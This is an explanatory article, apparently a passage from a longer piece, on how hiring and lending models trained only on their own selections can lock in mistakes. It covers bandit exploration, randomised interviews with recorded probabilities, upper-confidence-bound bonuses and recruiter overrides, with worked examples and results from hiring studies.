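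Computer scientists study this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best slot machine by playing them. A greedy rule always chooses the option with the best record so far. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) notes that the probability of a greedy rule abandoning the better option can be much higher than the probability that every early trial fails. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) identifies problems in which the greedy rule has a constant probability of getting permanently stuck on a worse option.

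*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) applied the idea to hiring. In its mathematical model, unprejudiced firms hire one worker at a time and share what they learn. Two groups of workers are equally skilled, but firms have to learn separately how each group's characteristics relate to skill. If early results for the minority group are unlucky, firms may stop hiring from it and never discover their error. Komiyama and Noda call this perpetual underestimation.

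Whether a firm learns to judge minority candidates accurately depends on who else applies. If each job attracts one candidate from each group, the majority candidate will sometimes look weak enough that the firm hires the minority candidate and learns from the result. If one minority candidate competes with many majority candidates, at least one of the others nearly always looks better, so the firm rarely gets to learn. In one theorem, the risk that the firm fails to learn persists once the number of majority candidates per job exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of hires, which is about ten for 1,000 hires.

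The two-type example has no such variation within a type, so it makes a mistake look more permanent than it might be at a real firm. A model that uses many characteristics may still choose some type B applicants because of their other strengths.

### Retraining on the model's own choices

Mistakes can also last when the firm has plenty of data. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, simulated a new bank using real distributions of US credit scores. The bank first lent to everyone above a cut-off score, then trained a model on the repayments to make later decisions. When the cut-off was 650 or higher, the resulting rule was essentially useless, however much repayment data the bank collected.

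Repeated retraining may not fix this. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a sequence of models cannot reach the best rule if the first cut-off is too strict and no later version accepts anyone the previous one rejected. Some learning algorithms behave this way because they change a decision only when the model makes an error on the training data, so they leave a model unchanged if it is right about everyone it accepts.

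*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example. Everyone in a population would succeed if accepted, but only 10% have a certain trait. The model has one parameter, and increasing it raises the scores of people with the trait and lowers everyone else's. If the model starts by accepting only people with the trait, all of them succeed, and retraining pushes the parameter to its maximum, which gives the other 90% the lowest scores the model can produce. With outcomes for everyone, retraining would have given both groups the same score.

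The proposed remedy keeps rejected applicants in the training data. The analyst sets a range for each one's probability of success, and the training procedure allows for the worst case within that range. This limits how far each retrained model can be from the one that complete outcomes would produce. The limit is tighter when the model rejects fewer people or the ranges are narrower. In a lending simulation, the method performed almost as well as retraining with everyone's outcomes. The result depends on whether the analyst can justify the ranges, as it does with the ranges for hidden selection.

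Retraining can also hide unfairness or create the appearance of it. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* considers a decision-maker who fills in missing outcomes with predictions before comparing two groups. When the comparison is of the share in each group who would succeed,

apparent gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₂e₂),

where r is the share of a group that the model rejects and e is the average prediction error among those people. Suppose 35% of each group would pass, and the model rejects 80% of group 1 and 90% of group 2. If the predictions are right for group 1 but 10 points too low for group 2, group 2's pass rate will appear to be 26%. The firm would see a gap of nine points where none exists.

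An algorithm trained to close the apparent gap could therefore close it through prediction errors and leave a true gap in place. The paper estimates those errors by weighting outcomes from every version of the model used so far, because someone the current version would reject may have had a chance of being accepted under an earlier one. The method also encourages exploration. In partly simulated tests, the resulting algorithm was about as fair as one with access to all the true outcomes.

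### What the model's own picks can show

A model that has made a lasting mistake can still pass the usual checks. In the invented example, the model predicts that 25% of its type A picks will pass, and 25% do, so its predictions are perfectly calibrated. Its yield is also steady. The firm might notice that its recruiters used to achieve 29.1%, but the new records would not show that type B is the reason. A high AUC among the model's picks would not be reassuring either, because it measures only how well the model ranks people it has already chosen.

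The results of candidates just above the cut-off are more useful. People just below it have almost the same scores, and the model rejected them on their scores alone, so they should do about as well, as long as the pass rate changes gradually with the score. If an interview costs 0.2 of the value of a successful candidate and 30% of the candidates just above the cut-off pass, interviewing them is worth the cost, and the firm should probably lower the cut-off a little.

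This reasoning gets weaker further down the list. Suppose the cut-off score is 60, 30% of applicants with that score pass, and the firm assumes that the pass rate changes by at most one percentage point per point of score. The pass rate would then be between 25% and 35% for applicants who score 55, but it could be anywhere from 0% to 70% for those who score 20. The model's worst mistakes may be about people it ranks near the bottom, like type B after five failures.

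*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses cautious extrapolation to look for improvements to deterministic rules. It applies this method to a tool that advises US judges on whether to release people before trial. For the tool's overall recommendation, the data were too noisy to support a change with reasonable certainty, so the method kept the existing rule.

If the firm lowers its cut-off in months with more vacancies, some people will get interviews in those months who would not have got them with the same score in other months. The firm can then learn about applicants who score between its lowest and highest cut-offs, provided that applicants with the same score are equally good in every month. Comparing offices with different cut-offs could help in the same way, but neither comparison covers people who score below every cut-off.

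### Choosing with known probabilities

To learn about all eligible applicants, the firm can give each one some chance of an interview, record each applicant's chance, and draw the interviewees at random using those chances. This can become part of how the model works, unlike a one-off set of random interviews.

Suppose a computer had chosen the original 220 interviewees by giving each type A applicant a 40% chance and each type B applicant a 10% chance. The firm's records could look the same as when recruiters chose. The weights for testing the proposed model would still be 0.25 and 3, and its estimated yield would still be 37.3%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. But the estimate would no longer depend on what recruiters knew, because chance alone would decide which applicants of each type got interviews. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) explains that this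 kind of randomisation makes the choice independent of the outcome by construction.

A firm can use one set of records to evaluate many screening rules. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) shows that if every option had some chance of being chosen, records of each choice, its probability and its result are enough to estimate without bias how any other rule would perform. For example, the firm could estimate that giving all 220 interviews to type B would yield 40%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points because the firm interviewed only 60 people of that type.

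The firm should save each probability when it makes the decision, together with the applicant's inputs, the model version and the result of the draw. If it reconstructs the probabilities later from a retrained model, the weights may be wrong.

Applicants don't all need the same chance of an interview. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that choosing everyone by coin flip would often be too costly or unethical, and that a small chance for each kind of applicant is enough. They also suggest a rule that always accepts people with good enough predictions and randomises only among the others. A firm could interview everyone above the cut-off and give people below it a smaller chance the lower their score.

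Another option is to choose interviewees at random, with probabilities proportional to the model's predictions. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied this approach for insurers, who can confirm fraud only in the claims they investigate. In their simulations, always investigating the most suspicious claims could prevent the model from ever learning the true pattern, while drawing claims in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud appeared to work. A hiring firm using this method would need to set a minimum probability of interview, because otherwise a type of applicant with an estimated pass rate of 0% would again get no interviews.

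As in ordinary reweighting, very small probabilities make the estimates unstable. The test also works better for rules that resemble the one that produced the records. In simulations of choosing a fixed number of people, *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found that the risk of a bad estimate depended on how far the tested rule and the original rule disagreed about whom to favour.

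The same paper tested effective sample size as a warning sign. It helped identify which sets of records were risky, but was much less helpful for deciding which of several rules to trust within one set, where its relationship with the error had the expected direction in only 58% of 450 cases. A firm comparing several new models shouldn't assume that the one with the largest effective sample has the most accurate estimate.

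### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

Li and colleagues' exploring model doesn't draw applicants at random. It uses an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, which ranks people by an optimistic estimate of how well they might do:

score = predicted hiring rate + 1.96 × B(x).

The first term is the model's estimate of the chance that an applicant with recorded information x would be hired if interviewed. The conventional supervised model ranks people by this term alone. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, where

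B(x) = √[(x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)].

Here x − x̄ is how far the applicant's characteristics are from the average. The matrix V adds up how much each characteristic varies, and how the characteristics vary together, among the people in the training data. For example, if few of those people had a particular degree, V is small in that direction, and dividing by it makes the bonus large for applicants who have it. As the firm interviews more people with that degree, V grows and the bonus shrinks.

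The multiplier, 1.96, sets the weight given to exploration. Li and colleagues chose it because it gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval in the standard formula. A multiplier of zero would turn the exploring model back into the supervised one.

The invented example has only one characteristic, so the formula can be worked out by hand. For the table, we assume that the model has results for 160 type A candidates, 40 of whom passed, and we measure x̄ in the training data.

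| Type B results so far | Predicted pass rate for B | Bonus for B, in points | Score for B | Score for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 passed | 0% | 86 | 86 | 28 |
| 6 of 20 passed | 30% | 41 | 71 | 30 |
| 24 of 60 passed | 40% | 22 | 62 | 33 |
| 3 of 60 passed | 5% | 22 | 27 | 33 |

After five failures, the greedy model would drop type B, but the exploring model ranks type B far ahead of type A because there is so little evidence about type B. As the bonus shrinks, type B stays ahead if it turns out to be good, but falls behind type A if only 3 of 60 pass. Type A's score rises slightly across the table because the average candidate becomes less like type A.

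In this example, the bonus is 22 points, but the usual margin of error for 24 passes out of 60 is about 12, so the bonus is not a literal margin of error. The score is best treated as a way to rank people.

A UCB rule also doesn't provide the exact weights described above, because once the training data are fixed, each applicant's chance of an interview is again 1 or 0. The firm keeps learning under this rule, but if it also wants to use its records to test other models, it should add some random choices. One alternative is Thompson sampling, which makes the choice itself random by drawing a plausible success rate for each kind of applicant and picking the highest.

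### Whom the exploring model would interview

At the Fortune 500 company, the supervised and exploring models would have changed the make-up of the interviewed group in opposite directions. The last row shows results for a version of the exploring model without data on race, ethnicity or gender.

| Group | Black or Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 13% | 29% |
| Interviewed by recruiters | 9.4% | 34% |
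| Chosen by supervised model | 4.2% | 40% |
| Chosen by exploring model | 24.3% | 33% |
| Chosen by exploring model without demographic data | 14% | 23% |

Both models would also have chosen more women, who made up 34% of the people the recruiters interviewed, 41% of the supervised model's picks and 38% of the exploring model's.

Nobody programmed the exploring model to increase diversity. Black and Hispanic applicants received slightly larger exploration bonuses on average, partly because they were a small share of the data and partly because they differed in other recorded ways. The model's estimated hiring yield was still well above the recruiters'.

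Removing the demographic data changed which applicants seemed unusual. The original model gave Asian applicants smaller bonuses because they were the largest group. Without that information, their less common education and work histories stood out more, and their share of the picks rose from 43% to 63%. Bonuses for Black and Hispanic applicants fell. A firm that removes race from an exploring model for legal reasons should therefore expect a different result from the 24.3%.

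### Learning from a replay of past decisions

Li and colleagues ran their models on past applications instead of using them to decide who was interviewed, so the models could learn only from candidates whom both the models and the recruiters had selected.

This resembles a method called replay, which keeps only the past decisions where the tested rule would have made the same choice. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) showed that replay gives unbiased results when the original choices were random, and tested it on data from Yahoo. Replay discards all other records, so with ten equally likely articles it would keep only a tenth of the data. Recruiters' choices were not random, so replaying them can also introduce bias.

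In Li and colleagues' theatre example, the model selects 50 theatre majors but gets results for only five. If those five are typical, its estimate of theatre majors' prospects will be right on average. But its uncertainty will fall more slowly than if it had seen results for all 50, and the bonus for being a theatre major would be roughly three times as large. In a replay, the exploring model may therefore keep choosing unusual applicants for longer than it would in live use.

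The 24.3% is therefore an estimate of what the exploring model would choose while it learns slowly. Li and colleagues found no downward trend in the share of Black and Hispanic candidates the model selected over the 16 months. They take this as a sign that these candidates did well enough to keep being chosen, but slow learning could also have kept the share high.

To get closer to live use, the researchers ran simulations that gave every applicant an invented outcome, so each model could learn from everyone it chose. In one simulation, Black applicants' chance of being hired rose steadily to 100% during 2018, while other groups' chances stayed the same. At several points in the year, the researchers checked whom each model would choose from the same set of early 2019 applicants.

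The exploring model began selecting more Black applicants much sooner than the supervised model did. At first it selected them because of their exploration bonuses. As more of those it selected succeeded, its predictions for Black applicants rose too, and by the end it selected almost nobody else. The supervised model reached a similar result later, because it had selected so few Black applicants that it had little data on their improvement. It adapted much faster when White or Asian applicants improved instead, since it already selected many of them.

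The researchers also simulated falling success rates. The exploring model quickly began selecting fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, although it still selected a few to continue learning.

These simulations show that the rule can respond to new evidence when it receives results for all its picks. The changes in quality were extreme and the outcomes were invented, so we can't tell from them how much a real firm would gain.

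### The cost of exploration

Exploration gives some applicants interviews that could have gone to others with better predictions. Suppose the invented firm's model has dropped type B after five failures, and the firm reserves 22 of its 220 interviews for randomly chosen type B applicants. The model predicts that this will result in 5.5 fewer successful candidates. If type B's true pass rate is 40%, the firm instead gains 3.3 successful candidates on average, and there is an 84% chance that type B's estimated pass rate will rise above type A's 25% after one round. If the true rate is 10%, the firm loses an average of 3.3 successful candidates each round until it stops exploring.

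How long a firm should keep exploring depends on how long it expects to use what it learns. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) found that greedy rules do well when there are many options and relatively few decisions. With enough options, several good ones are likely to succeed early, so a greedy rule can find one without deliberate exploration. A firm filling a few vacancies in a job it won't advertise again may therefore have little reason to explore.

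Komiyama and Noda propose exploring only at first. In their model, a government subsidises hires from the group that firms know least about, then ends the subsidy once firms have enough data to keep learning from the ordinary variation among candidates. The total cost grows far more slowly with the number of hires than the cost of a permanent subsidy. An employer could similarly reduce its exploratory interviews once it has enough results for each kind of applicant. But if it stops them completely, it may be slow to notice a later change in a group's prospects, as the supervised model was in Li and colleagues' simulations.

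### When people override the model

Many firms let recruiters change a model's decisions, so unobservables can again affect who gets an interview. A recruiter may remove someone after a phone call or add someone a colleague recommends. The model's inputs then no longer fully explain the selection.

Suppose the computer draws 60 type B applicants at random, 24 of whom would pass. Recruiters cancel 20 of the interviews, correctly judging that most of those 20 applicants are weak. Only four of them would have passed. The other 40 applicants produce 20 passes. An analyst who uses only those results will estimate type B's pass rate at 50%, when it is really 40%.

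From the record of the draw, the analyst knows that 20 of the 60 are missing, so type B's pass rate must be between 20/60 and 40/60, or 33% and 67%, before allowing for chance. This range is much narrower than the one when recruiters chose everyone. The analyst should leave out anyone the recruiters added, since the computer didn't draw them.

The simplest solution is to stop recruiters from cancelling the randomly drawn interviews unless an applicant turns out to be ineligible. If the firm can't do that, it can still keep a random share of the interviews that recruiters want to cancel. For instance, interviewing a random 10 of the 20 and counting each of them twice would give an unbiased estimate for the whole group.

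This would also show whether the overrides are any good. Li and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), which found that firms had worse hiring outcomes when people made exceptions to an algorithm's suggestions. Recruiters at another firm may have better reasons for their exceptions. If the candidates whose interviews they wanted to cancel rarely pass, the firm should find out what the recruiters noticed and consider recording it for the model to use.
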